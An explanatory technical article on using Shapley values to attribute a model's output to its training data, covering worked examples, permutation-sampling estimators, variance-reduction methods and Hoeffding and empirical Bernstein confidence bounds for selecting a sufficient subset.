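# Shapley values for tracing a model output to its training data, and confidence bounds for finding a sufficient subset

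## What is being attributed, and what is a Shapley value?

Training-data attribution means tracing a machine-learning model's behaviour back to the data it was trained on. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Since 2019, researchers have used it to divide credit for a trained model among the pieces of its training data. Each piece is credited with what it adds on average when the pieces are added in random order.

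People want such a division for different reasons, including payment. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, describe a data market they were building with one of the largest hospitals in the United States. Patients submit part of their medical records, analysts pay to train models on them, and somebody has to split the payment among the patients. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the case of a data partner who may instead be content with a public acknowledgement that the model's developers used the data.

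A narrower question, for someone tracing one particular answer to its source, is which part of the training data would have been enough to produce it. A part is enough if the model, retrained on that part alone, would still give the same answer.

### Players, coalitions and the value function

In the game theory terms used here, a *player* is one unit of data that receives credit. It can be a single training example, a larger group of data, or part of an example. In *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), a method for text-to-image models, the players are contributors such as artists, each represented by all of their training data. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) uses whole datasets of human preferences as players. In *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhao and Huai, 2026), players can be as small as the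 individual reasoning steps inside a training example. There are n players, N is the set of all of them, and a *coalition* is any subset of N, including the empty set and N itself.

The *value function* v gives every coalition S a score, v(S), based on what a model does when trained only on the data in S. It is convenient to let scores run from 0 to 1 and to set the empty coalition's score to 0, as in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Setting the empty coalition's score to 0 is a slight idealisation, since a model that has learned nothing will still guess some yes-or-no questions right. The *marginal contribution* of player i to a coalition S is the change in score when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). It can be negative, because a mislabelled example can make a model worse.

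Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, point out that the score depends on the learning algorithm and the performance metric, both of which are built into v, as well as on the data. A patient's record may matter a lot to a logistic regression and little to a neural network, or matter for predicting whether heart disease occurs but not the age at which it starts. The score also depends on which other records are in the pool, so a piece of data has no worth independent of the algorithm, the metric and the other data.

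Suppose there are four sources, A, B, C and D, and a model answers a certain question correctly if its training data include A or both B and C. A might be a reference entry that states the answer, B and C two articles that each contain half of the needed facts, and D an article about something else. Then v(S) is 1 for any coalition S that contains A or both B and C, and 0 for every other coalition. Ten of the sixteen possible coalitions score 1.

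This v is an *all-or-nothing value* for one output. Most work on data valuation instead uses accuracy averaged over a test set. Wang and colleagues, for example, define v(S) as the accuracy on held-out data of a model trained on S. The two kinds of value can give the same source very different amounts of credit. Suppose the test set has 1,000 questions and A helps with only one of them. Accuracy is the average of 1,000 single-question values, so by the linearity axiom below, A's Shapley value for accuracy is the average of its 1,000 single-question Shapley values. If A gets two thirds of the credit on its one question, its credit for average accuracy is about 0.0007, which would look like noise. The single-output value is therefore the right one for tracing one answer. Li and colleagues use this kind of value, setting v(S) to 1 if a model trained only on S succeeds on the test question at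 hand and 0 if it fails.

### Enough data and indispensable data

A coalition is *sufficient* if a model trained on it alone produces the output. In the example, the smallest sufficient coalitions are {A} and {B, C}.

By contrast, data are necessary if the output disappears without them. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) studies necessity by looking for the smallest set of training points whose removal before training would flip a given prediction. In the four-source example, the smallest such sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. Removing a single source is not enough, because A alone can produce the output, and so can B and C together.

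This matters because the most natural way to score a piece of data is to delete it, retrain the model and see how much worse it does. This method is called *leave-one-out*, and the score is v(N) − v(N∖{i}). In the example, every source scores zero. Three of the four can help the model answer correctly, but they get no credit because the model still answers correctly when any one of them is removed.

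### The formula, in two forms

The Shapley value gets around the backup problem by looking at each player in many different companies, including small ones where the backup is absent. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To form the coalition, put the players in a random order, with all n! orders equally likely. Let P(i, π) stand for the players who come before i in the order π. Then the Shapley value of i is

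φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders π, of [ v(P(i, π) ∪ {i}) − v(P(i, π)) ].

This is easy to do by hand for the four sources. Adding D never changes anything, so only the six possible orders of A, B and C matter.

| Order of arrival | Value after each arrival | Player who turns 0 into 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 1, 1 | A |
| A, C, B | 1, 1, 1 | A |
| B, A, C | 0, 1, 1 | A |
| B, C, A | 0, 1, 1 | C |
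| C, A, B | 0, 1, 1 | A |
| C, B, A | 0, 1, 1 | B |

A turns the value from 0 to 1 in four orders out of six, B in one and C in one. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for A, 1/6 for B, 1/6 for C and 0 for D. (Including D gives 24 orders and counts of 16, 4, 4 and 0, so the fractions are the same.) When a value function takes only the values 0 and 1 and never falls as players join, a player's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which that player turns the value from 0 to 1. Political scientists use the same fraction to measure voting power in committees and call it the Shapley–Shubik index.

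With graded scores, several players can add something in the same order. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through a game in which players 1, 2 and 3 score 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 together score 18, 1 and 3 score 21, 2 and 3 score 23, and all three score 25. Player 1 adds 7 in four of the six orders and 2 in the two orders where it comes last, so it adds 32/6, or about 5.3, on average.

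The second form of the formula runs over coalitions instead of orders:

φᵢ = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here |S| is the number of players in S. The factorials count the orders in which i arrives immediately after the members of S. Those members come first, in any of |S|! arrangements, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 players come after i, in any order. The weight is also the probability of drawing S by first picking a coalition size from 0 to n − 1, with each size equally likely, and then picking a coalition of that size at random.

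With n = 4, A adds 1 to the empty coalition, which has weight 1/4. It also adds 1 to {B}, {C}, {D}, {B, D} and {C, D}, which have weight 1/12 each. It adds nothing to {B, C} or {B, C, D}, which already produce the right answer. The total is 1/4 + 5/12 = 2/3, as before.

### Why this average and no other

Plenty of other averages are possible, so the choice needs a defence. The usual one is a list of axioms, four in the version that Rozemberczki and colleagues give:

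- *Efficiency*: the players' values add up to the value of the full set.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same value.
- *Null player*: a player who never changes the score of any coalition gets zero.
- *Linearity*: if the score is the sum of two scores, each player's value is the sum of its values for the two.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. His 1953 version had three axioms because it combined efficiency and the null-player condition, according to the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

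In the example, B and C get equal shares because of symmetry, and D gets nothing because of the null-player axiom. Linearity connects the credit for one question to the credit for a whole test set.

Collecting credit up to a threshold relies on the efficiency axiom, which requires the Shapley values to sum to v(N) − v(∅), the score with all the data minus the score with none. Within any single order, the marginal contributions are successive changes in the score from v(∅) to v(N), so they sum to the difference between the two. Shapley values average these contributions over orders, so they have the same sum. When the full model gets the question right and scores 1, and the empty one scores 0, the values sum to 1, as in 2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 0 = 1. Jia and colleagues call this property group rationality.

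Efficiency is also the property that leave-one-out lacks, as the four zeros in the example show. Leave-one-out satisfies the null-player condition, symmetry and additivity (another name for linearity). Ghorbani and Zou are therefore not quite right to present the Shapley formula as the only rule, up to a constant factor, that satisfies those three conditions. Uniqueness also requires efficiency.

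### A third of the credit can be enough

A model trained on B and C answers the question, so together they suffice, but they hold only 1/3 of the credit. A also suffices, and holds the other 2/3. A coalition can therefore be enough for the output and still have a small total, because another sufficient coalition received most of the credit.

The converse problem appears in one of Shapley's own examples, a 1967 glove market where a left and a right glove together sell for a dollar and unpaired gloves are worthless. If one trader has a right glove and two others have a left glove each, Shapley computes values of 2/3 for the owner of the right glove and 1/6 for each of the others. These are exactly the credits of A, B and C, but what each group can achieve is different. The two owners of left gloves achieve nothing together because they can't make a pair, and the owner of the right glove achieves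 nothing alone despite having 2/3 of the credit.

The two games have the same Shapley values because every order of the sources has a reverse. Suppose we start with all four sources and remove them one at a time in a random order. The source whose removal turns the answer from right to wrong is the same one that would turn 0 into 1 if we added the sources in the reverse order. Averaged over all orders, each source gets the same credit for building the answer up as for its collapse. The glove market is the four-source example seen from the removal side. The pairs of traders who can sell a pair of gloves correspond to {A, B} and {A, C}, the sets whose removal destroys the answer. Shapley values alone therefore can't separate data that are enough from data that are indispensable. For example, the values 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 don't show whether A alone would produce the answer.

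### From cooperative games to training data

For its first decades, Shapley's rule was used mostly in economics. Machine-learning researchers first used it to decide which *features*, the input variables of a model, to keep. A few early papers applied it to personal data, but according to Jia and colleagues, they considered only simplified cases in which the value function was simple enough for an exact formula. A model trained on real data has no such formula, so the only general way to find v(S) is to train a model on S and evaluate it.

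Two papers in 2019 applied the rule to real training sets. Jia and colleagues focused on approximating the values with fewer training runs. Ghorbani and Zou's paper, *Data Shapley*, gave the idea its current name. In one experiment, they took three datasets with some wrong labels, trained a different kind of model on each, and inspected the examples in order, starting with the least valuable. They found the wrong labels early in all three datasets. Ranking by leave-one-out worked reasonably well for the logistic regression, but only about as well as random inspection for the other two models.

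Ghorbani and Zou then used medical records from the UK Biobank, a large British health database, to train models on 1,000 patients at a time to predict cancer diagnoses. Predictions got worse when they removed the most valuable patients first, and improved when they removed the least valuable first. When they treated 22 whole health centres as the players, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the population as a whole, but Nottingham patients with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou plausibly suggest that the centre's data therefore led the model to rely less on age.

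All of these experiments score a model by its performance on a test set. They are good evidence that Shapley values identify harmful and helpful data, but they don't directly show why a model gave one particular answer, or whether training on a small subset of the data would have produced it.

### From credit to a coalition

Shapley values can be computed exactly only for very small cases. The number of coalitions grows from sixteen with four sources to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with a thousand patients, and each coalition requires a training run. Any practical method therefore has to estimate the values from a sample and allow for the chance that the estimates are too high. Li and colleagues do this in four steps for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

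1. **Sample.** Draw M random orders of the players. Go through each order, train on the growing coalition, and record how much each player changes the score. A player's average over the M orders is its estimated Shapley value.
2. **Bound.** Subtract from every estimate a radius b, wide enough that all n true values lie above their lower bounds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. **Rank.** Sort the players by lower bound, highest first.
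4. **Add up.** Go down the list and sum the lower bounds until the total reaches a threshold t. The players collected so far are the selected coalition.

If the sampling were perfect, b would be zero and the bounds would equal the true values. With t = 0.6, the procedure would select {A}. With t = 0.8, it would select A and either B or C, although A alone is enough. It would not select {B, C} at any threshold, because A always comes first.

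## How does sampling random orders estimate the values?

The Shapley value is an average over all n! orders, so a random sample of orders can estimate it. The standard procedure, *permutation sampling* (a permutation is an order), works as follows.

1. Give every player a running total of zero.
2. Shuffle the players into a random order, with all n! orders equally likely.
3. Start from the empty coalition, with score v(∅).
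4. Add the next player in the order, train a model on the enlarged coalition and compute its score. Add the change in score to that player's running total.
5. Repeat line 4 until every player has joined.
6. Return to line 2 with a fresh shuffle, until there have been M orders. Then divide each running total by M.

If Xᵢ(m) is the change that player i makes in the m-th order, the estimate is φ̂ᵢ = (1/M) × [Xᵢ(1) + … + Xᵢ(M)]. Recent work on valuing whole datasets, such as *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026), still defines the estimator this way.

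Suppose that four shuffles of the four sources give these orders:

| Order drawn | Score after each arrival | Source that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| C, A, D, B | 0, 1, 1, 1 | A |
| B, D, C, A | 0, 0, 1, 1 | C |
| A, D, B, C | 1, 1, 1, 1 | A |
| D, B, A, C | 0, 0, 1, 1 | A |

The estimates are 0.75 for A, 0 for B, 0.25 for C and 0 for D, while the true values are 0.667, 0.167, 0.167 and 0. B and C are interchangeable, but by chance C completed the pair in one of the four sampled orders and B in none. B gets the credit in one order out of six, so the chance that it gets none in four random orders is (5/6)⁴, or 48%.

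### Right on average, exact in total

The estimate is *unbiased*, which means that its average over all possible samples is the true value. A shuffle is equally likely to produce any of the n! orders, so the expected value of Xᵢ(m) is player i's marginal contribution averaged over all n! orders, which is the definition of φᵢ. The estimate is the mean of M such quantities, so its expected value is also φᵢ. This argument relies on each order being uniformly random, but not on the orders being independent of one another.

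The estimates also always sum to v(N) − v(∅), as the exact values do, for any number of sampled orders M. The intermediate scores cancel within each order and leave this difference, so the average over orders has the same sum. *New allocation rule based on graph structures* (2025), which uses the same sampler for economic networks, lists this as "exact efficiency per sample".

The total is already correct after a single order, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual values are accurate. It only means that their errors sum to zero. In the example, A and C each received 0.083 too much, and B received 0.167 too little.

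### The cost of an order

The score just before a player arrives is the score just after the previous arrival, so one order takes n evaluations of v rather than 2n. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, count n + 1 because they include the empty coalition. M orders take M × n evaluations, while computing exact values requires scoring all 2ⁿ coalitions.

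With four sources, sampling four orders saves nothing, because it takes 16 evaluations and there are only 16 coalitions. With 20 sources, sampling 1,000 orders takes 20,000 evaluations, while evaluating every coalition takes about a million. With 100 sources, the same number of orders takes 100,000 evaluations, compared with about 10³⁰ for every coalition. That is still a lot if each evaluation requires training a model.

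### How far off is the estimate?

Let σᵢ² be the variance of player i's marginal contribution over random orders, that is, its average squared distance from φᵢ. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so the total of M contributions has variance Mσᵢ². Dividing the total by M divides its variance by M², which gives

Var(φ̂ᵢ) = σᵢ²/M.

The typical error is the square root of this, σᵢ/√M. Halving the error takes four times as many orders, and gaining one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

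For an all-or-nothing value that is *monotone*, meaning that it never falls when a player joins, σᵢ² has a simple form. Each Xᵢ(m) is 1 if player i turns the score from 0 to 1 and 0 otherwise, and it is 1 with probability φᵢ. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the average of its square is also φᵢ. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

Var(φ̂ᵢ) = φᵢ(1 − φᵢ)/M.

With 100 orders, the typical error is 0.047 for A and 0.037 for B. It is zero for D, which never changes the score. For the same φᵢ, a monotone value with graded scores between 0 and 1 has a typical error no larger than this, because the square of a contribution between 0 and 1 is no larger than the contribution itself.

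Small absolute errors can still be large relative to the values. If a training example has a Shapley value of 0.001, it gets the credit once on average in 1,000 orders, and there is a 37% chance that it never does. Estimating its value to within about 10% takes roughly 100,000 orders.

### From the Electoral College to finite samples

In an early use of the method, Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley's 1960 RAND memorandum, *Values of Large Games, IV*, treated the US Electoral College as a game and estimated each state's power from random orders. In each order, the state whose votes complete a majority gets the credit, so this is a monotone all-or-nothing value. Mann and Shapley (1962) computed the values exactly for a 51-player version in *Values of Large Games, VI*. Both the sampled and exact results showed that the system favours the larger states.

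In *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009) extended the method to cooperative games of any kind. They based their error bound on the central limit theorem, under which the mean of a large sample approximately follows a bell curve. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013) objected in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* that the theorem describes the limit as the sample grows to infinity. At any finite M, the bound has an error of unknown size.

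If an example with a Shapley value of 0.001 gets no credit in any of 1,000 sampled orders, its sample variance is zero. The usual bell-curve confidence interval then shrinks to the single point 0, which excludes the true value.

Maleki and colleagues replaced the bound with two that hold at every sample size. If the variance is at most σ², sampling σ²/(δε²) orders keeps one player's error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = δ = 0.05 and a variance of 1/4, the largest possible for contributions between 0 and 1, this is 2,000 orders. Their other bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the range of the contributions and requires 738 orders for the same ε and δ.

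The range-based bound requires one player's M contributions to be independent of each other. In permutation sampling they are, because each comes from a separate shuffle. Contributions of different players within the same order are not independent, since only one source in the example can get the credit. But Maleki and colleagues point out that the same orders can be used for all players without affecting any one player's bound.

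### Stopping an order early

Training examples added late in a long order usually change the model's score very little, and measuring each change requires a training run on nearly the full dataset. Ghorbani and Zou therefore truncate the order once the score comes within a set tolerance of the full model's score, and record a zero for every example not yet added.

With a monotone all-or-nothing value and v(N) = 1, truncation does not reduce accuracy, because every change after the score reaches 1 is zero. In the four-source example, a truncated order takes 2.1 evaluations on average, compared with 4 for a full order.

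Stopping early introduces a bias when scores are graded. In the three-player game from Rozemberczki and colleagues, players 2 and 3 score 23 together, and all three score 25. With a tolerance of 3, both orders in which player 1 comes last stop before adding player 1, so its contribution of 2 is counted as 0. As more orders are sampled, player 1's estimate converges to 28/6, or about 4.7, instead of its true value of 32/6, or about 5.3.

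For a monotone value, though, the bias is always downward and never exceeds the tolerance, so a lower bound computed from truncated orders is conservative.

Truncation is more troublesome when the value isn't monotone. Suppose that D contains a misprint that spoils the answer when the model has B and C but not A. D's true value is now −1/12, because it breaks a correct answer in two of the 24 orders. Truncation stops before D arrives in both of those orders, so D's estimate is always 0, which is too high. A's estimate averages 10/12 instead of 11/12, because A no longer gets credit for repairing the damage. The estimates still sum to exactly 1, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the error.

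Truncated contributions remain independent across orders, so the simplest confidence bounds still apply, but to the truncated average rather than the Shapley value.

### Choosing orders that disagree

Independently sampled orders sometimes provide much the same information. Several methods instead choose orders that complement one another, which can reduce the variance of the estimates without biasing them.

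*Antithetic* sampling uses each random order together with its reverse. If ρ is the correlation between a player's contributions in the two orders, the variance becomes σᵢ²(1 + ρ)/M, where M is still the total number of orders, including the reversed ones. In the four-source example, A gets the credit at least once in every such pair. Its ρ is −1/2, so its variance halves. For B, ρ is −1/5 and the variance falls by a fifth.

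Reversal can also waste half of the training runs. Suppose there are three articles and any two of them are enough. The second to arrive always gets the credit, and it is still second when the order is reversed, so the reversed order adds no information.

*Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling* (Illés and Kerényi, 2019) looks for a better way to pair orders than matching each with its reverse. It uses a pilot sample to find which swaps of position make a player's two contributions most negatively correlated. The method did at least as well as independent sampling in seven of eight test games, and in five of them it improved the estimates by almost 60% on average. However, the search is specific to one player at a time, while plain sampling gets all n players' contributions from every order.

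*Stratified* sampling fixes the player's position and samples each position separately. A contributes 1 whenever it arrives first or second and 0 whenever it arrives last, so its contribution varies only when it arrives third. Splitting the draws equally over the four positions cuts the variance of A's estimate to a quarter. *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* (Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues, 2017) gives more draws to the positions where contributions vary most, and reports gains of around 30% on average and more than 80% at best. But each draw requires two evaluations and helps estimate only one player's value. Mitchell and colleagues had to leave this method out for their two largest tabular datasets because it needs at least 2n² samples.

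Mitchell and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. Their players were the input features of a trained model, not training data, so evaluations were cheap. On six tabular datasets with decision-tree models, antithetic sampling had the lowest error of the existing methods every time. They then tested new ways of spreading orders evenly:

- *Orthogonal* sampling places orders on a high-dimensional sphere and draws them in batches at right angles to each other, along with their reverses.
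- *Sobol* sampling takes its points on the sphere from a standard quasi-random sequence, which fills space more evenly than chance would.
- *Kernel herding* adds one order at a time, each as unlike the earlier ones as possible.

Orthogonal sampling had lower error than antithetic sampling on all six datasets once the samples were large enough, while Sobol sampling had higher error than antithetic sampling on four. Sobol sampling had the lowest error on each of eight photographs divided into 256 tiles.

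They also measured *discrepancy*, the unevenness of a set of orders. An estimate's error is at most the discrepancy times a number that depends on how much the player's contribution varies between orders. For 1,000 orders the average discrepancies were:

| Method | 10 players | 50 players | 200 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antithetic | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Orthogonal | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
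| Sobol | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Kernel herding | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.026 |

Herding halves the discrepancy for 10 players, but its advantage nearly disappears for 200, and choosing the orders alone then takes four minutes. Training sets usually have far more than 200 examples, so herding is likely to offer only a modest gain for them.

Most of these methods leave fewer independent draws for a confidence bound. An order and its reverse are dependent, so only the average of each pair counts as an independent draw, and M orders yield M/2 of them. A bound that depends only on the number and range of the draws then gets about 40% wider, even if the estimate has become more accurate. The same applies to Illés and Kerényi's pairs. Orthogonal batches contain 2(n − 1) orders each, so with 50 players, 980 orders amount to ten independent draws. A whole Sobol or herded set counts as a single draw,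 so it must be repeated with fresh randomness to give a bound of this kind. Stratified draws stay independent if the number for each position is fixed in advance and not adjusted to the same draws.

### Sampling coalitions instead of orders

Other estimators don't use orders. The oldest, Owen's, picks a probability q, includes each of the other players with probability q, records what player i adds, and averages over q from 0 to 1. For A, the expected contribution at q is 1 − q², the chance that B and C are not both present. Its average over q is 2/3, A's exact Shapley value, but the usual trapezoid rule on a grid of 0, 1/2 and 1 gives 0.625. In *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*, Pollmann and Staudacher (2026) show that Owen sampling, a popular version from 2021, is biased, and they propose unbiased replacements. Drawing a new random q each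 time also removes the grid's bias and keeps a player's draws independent.

Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, write the value as the average score of random coalitions that include player i, minus the average score of random coalitions that exclude it. For player A, these averages are 1 and 1/3. This split lets their method, SVARM, use each evaluated coalition to update the estimates for many players at once. The method is unbiased, and the draws behind each average are independent, but the number of draws each player gets is random.

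With T evaluations, they bound the variance of each estimate by a multiple of log n/(T − n), compared with n/T for permutation sampling. But n/T is a worst case. If the value function is monotone and always 0 or 1, the exact variance under permutation sampling is φᵢ(1 − φᵢ)n/T, where φᵢ is player i's Shapley value. This is about 1/T for a player with a typical share of 1/n.

Jia and colleagues adapt *group testing*, in which laboratories pool samples to run fewer tests. They score random coalitions, use the scores to estimate the difference in value between each pair of players, and then find values that fit these differences and have the right total. The number of evaluations grows as n(log n)², compared with n² log n in their bound for permutation sampling. Because the values come from solving a set of constraints, there are no independent draws for each player from which to compute a simple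 bound.

The most recent of these methods is from *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026). It draws a coalition size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)), then draws a random coalition of that size and uses its score to update every player's estimate. It also subtracts the average score of the sampled coalitions from every score. This doesn't change the Shapley values, because a constant score gives no player any credit, but it reduces the variance by making the averaged numbers smaller. The estimates still sum exactly to v(N) − v(∅). The adjusted scores are not independent, even though the coalitions are, because the average subtracted from each score is computed from the same sample.

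*Adalina*'s guarantee covers the length of the error vector, which is the square root of the sum of all players' squared errors. For n players and scores between 0 and 1, this length stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ after (36nD/ε²) × ln(4/δ) evaluations, where D is a constant below π². With 1,000 players and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.5 million/ε² evaluations. Jia and colleagues' bound for permutation sampling gives 21 million/ε² for the same accuracy.

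The comparison makes the newer method look better than it is when the value is monotone and all-or-nothing. The Shapley values then sum to at most 1, so the players' variances under permutation sampling add up to less than 1/M, however many players there are, and the expected squared length of the error is below n/T. By Li, Yu and Low's formula, *Adalina*'s is about π²p(1 − p)n/T when there are many players, where p is the fraction of sampled coalitions that succeed. At p = 1/2 this is 2.5n/T, and it falls below n/T only if p is under about 0.11 or over about 0.89. Their experiments too used input features as players, so they don't show which method is better for training data. Even with input features, a variant of KernelSHAP, an older method, sometimes estimated Shapley values significantly better than *Adalina* did.

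The gap is even wider if the aim is to keep each player's error below ε. Ushioda, Tanaka and Matsui (2021) prove in *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games* that ln(2n/δ)/(2ε²) random orders are enough to do this for all players at once with probability at least 1 − δ. They study voting games, but their proof relies only on one player getting the credit in each order. For 1,000 players and δ = 0.05, this takes 5,300/ε² evaluations, less than a two-hundredth of what *Adalina*'s guarantee requires. Plain permutation sampling, which Li, Zhao and Huai use, is therefore a sensible choice for bounding each player's error individually.

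## How is a lower bound made to hold for every player at once?

Sampling errors raise some players' estimates and lower others, so the players with the highest estimates tend to be overestimated. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the radius b from every estimate. They derive b from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error for one player, and a union bound, which extends the limit to all players.

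### From one player to all

Hoeffding's inequality concerns the average of M independent quantities that all lie in an interval of width w. The probability that this average is off by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2Mε²/w²).

The probability falls exponentially with M because a large error requires many independent draws to be off in the same direction. The inequality requires independence, and a player's contributions in M different shuffles are independent. If scores lie between 0 and 1, each contribution lies between −1 and 1, so w = 2 and the limit becomes 2 exp(−Mε²/2).

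The union bound says that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the probabilities of the individual failures. If each of the n players may fail with probability δ/n, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. Setting 2 exp(−Mb²/2) equal to δ/n and solving for b gives the radius in the form that Li and colleagues use:

b = 2√(ln(2n/δ)/(2M)).

The players' errors are not independent, because all players share the same M orders. The union bound still holds, because the sum of the players' failure probabilities is never less than the chance of at least one failure. The sum is exact if no two failures can happen together, and otherwise it is too large because it counts the overlap more than once. Only the orders have to be independent of one another.

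Li and colleagues' experiments use M = 256 and δ = 0.25. The radius b is 0.165 for 4 players, 0.229 for 100 and 0.313 for 35,000, the number of training examples in the larger of their two datasets. Going from 4 players to 35,000 multiplies the number of players by 8,750 but less than doubles b. Keeping b fixed over that range would take only 3.6 times as many orders, because each player's failure probability falls exponentially with M, while its share of δ falls only as 1/n.

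An inequality without the exponential would require far more orders. Under the variance-based bound of Maleki and colleagues, which comes from Chebyshev's inequality, 8,750 times as many players would require 8,750 times as many orders. One of Kolpaczki and colleagues' guarantees for a stratified version of SVARM is of this type.

The logarithm also makes a stricter δ affordable. With 35,000 players, lowering δ from 0.25 to 0.01 only raises b from 0.313 to 0.351.

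Still, 0.313 is a lot to subtract when 35,000 players share a total credit of 1. The average value is about 0.00003, and a player's lower bound is above zero only if its estimate exceeds 0.313.

The radius is also very conservative. In the four-source example with 256 orders, δ allows a one in four chance that some estimate is too high by 0.165 or more, but the true chance is below one in ten million.

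### Overestimates and the range of a contribution

Li and colleagues use a two-sided inequality, which covers estimates that are too high or too low. Their procedure needs only lower bounds, which fail only when an estimate is too high, so the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality is enough. It doesn't have the factor of 2 in front of the exponential, so ln(2n/δ) becomes ln(n/δ).

Knowing that v is monotone helps much more. Contributions then lie between 0 and 1, w is 1 instead of 2, and the radius halves to √(ln(n/δ)/(2M)). Without this knowledge, the same reduction would take four times as many orders. With M = 256 and δ = 0.25, the radii are:

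| Players | Li and colleagues | One-sided | One-sided, v monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.147 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 0.229 | 0.216 | 0.108 |
| 35,000 | 0.313 | 0.304 | 0.152 |

The factor of two in the width explains why published sample sizes can differ fourfold. *Efficient Sampling Approaches to Shapley Value Approximation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) states the requirement in terms of the range of the scores. For scores between 0 and 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, its formula gives 2,952 orders for one player. The formula of Maleki and colleagues gives 738 orders if the *contributions* have a range of 1.

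The assumed range can easily be wider than necessary. *From Points to Coalitions* (Xiao, Dou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two inequalities to clusters of training data, also with 256 orders. Its scores lie between 0 and B, so contributions lie between −B and B. The paper allows for contributions between −2B and 2B because it uses only the fact that the scores have absolute value at most B. With the narrower range, a quarter of the orders would give the same guarantee.

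Monotonicity is hard to establish for training data. A single negative contribution disproves it, and one could exist even if none appears in 256 sampled orders. Graded scores allow a weaker assumption, that no player ever lowers the score by more than c. The width is then 1 + c, and the one-sided radius is (1 + c)√(ln(n/δ)/(2M)).

### Radii that shrink with the observed variance

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable contributions that the range permits. Most training examples rarely change the answer, so their contributions vary much less than that. *Empirical Bernstein bounds* take advantage of this by using the variance observed in the sample. The best-known one is due to Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. For contributions between 0 and 1, with V as a player's sample variance and δ/n as its share of the failure probability,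 the one-sided radius is

√(2V ln(2n/δ)/M) + 7 ln(2n/δ)/(3(M − 1)).

The logarithm contains a 2 again because the bound can now fail in two ways. The average can be too high, or the sample variance can be misleadingly low.

The first term shrinks with the variance. The second doesn't, but it falls as 1/M rather than 1/√M, so it matters less as the sample grows. Suppose that one of 100 players has a value of 0.001, v is monotone and all-or-nothing, and δ = 0.25. After 100,000 orders, the one-sided Hoeffding radius is 0.0055, which is larger than the player's value. The empirical Bernstein radius is about 0.0005, small enough to show that the value is positive. Hoeffding's inequality would need about three million orders to show this.

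With small samples the second term dominates. *Finite-sample certification of coverage regret for budgeted document selection* (2026), which bounds differences between document selections, notes that low variance alone does not remove this term. With 256 orders and 35,000 players, the term is 0.115 even for a player who never changed the score. High variance can also cancel the empirical Bernstein bound's advantage. A's variance of 0.222 is close to the maximum of 0.25, so its empirical Bernstein radius is larger than the monotone Hoeffding radius at any sample size.

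The empirical Bernstein bound compares more favourably if contributions can be negative, as Li and colleagues assume. Widening the range from 1 to 2 doubles the whole Hoeffding radius but only the second term of the empirical Bernstein radius. With four players and 256 orders, the empirical Bernstein radius is then about 0.14 for A, 0.125 for B and 0.063 for D, compared with 0.165 for all of them under the formula of Li and colleagues.

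Burgess and Chapman (2019), in *Stratified Finite Empirical Bernstein Sampling*, combine the idea with stratified sampling. Their bound uses the variance within each position in the order, so differences between positions no longer count as noise. For a large number T of draws for one player, split equally over the positions, and contributions between 0 and 1, it is approximately

√(ln(6/p) × (4/17 + 2s²)/T),

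where s² is the average variance within a position and p is the player's failure probability.

The 4/17 comes from a simplification in the proof and remains even if the variance is zero. Stratifying cuts the variance of A's estimate to a quarter, which ought to halve its radius. But with p = 0.0625, one player's share of δ = 0.25 when n = 4, the stratified bound is less than 5% narrower than the two-sided Hoeffding bound for a monotone value, and it is wider than the one-sided version.

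The bound is more useful for deciding where to sample next. In *Approximating the Shapley Value Using Stratified Empirical Bernstein Sampling* (2021), Burgess and Chapman choose each draw to shrink the bound as much as possible. In four games with 15 players, this gave more accurate estimates than earlier methods in almost every comparison. At large budgets, some of the gain probably came from never drawing the same coalition twice, since the other methods allowed repeats. They point out that the choice of draws depends more on the shape of the inequality than on its accuracy as a bound, so it may even help to use ranges that are too small. Doing so is acceptable for an estimate but would invalidate a guarantee.

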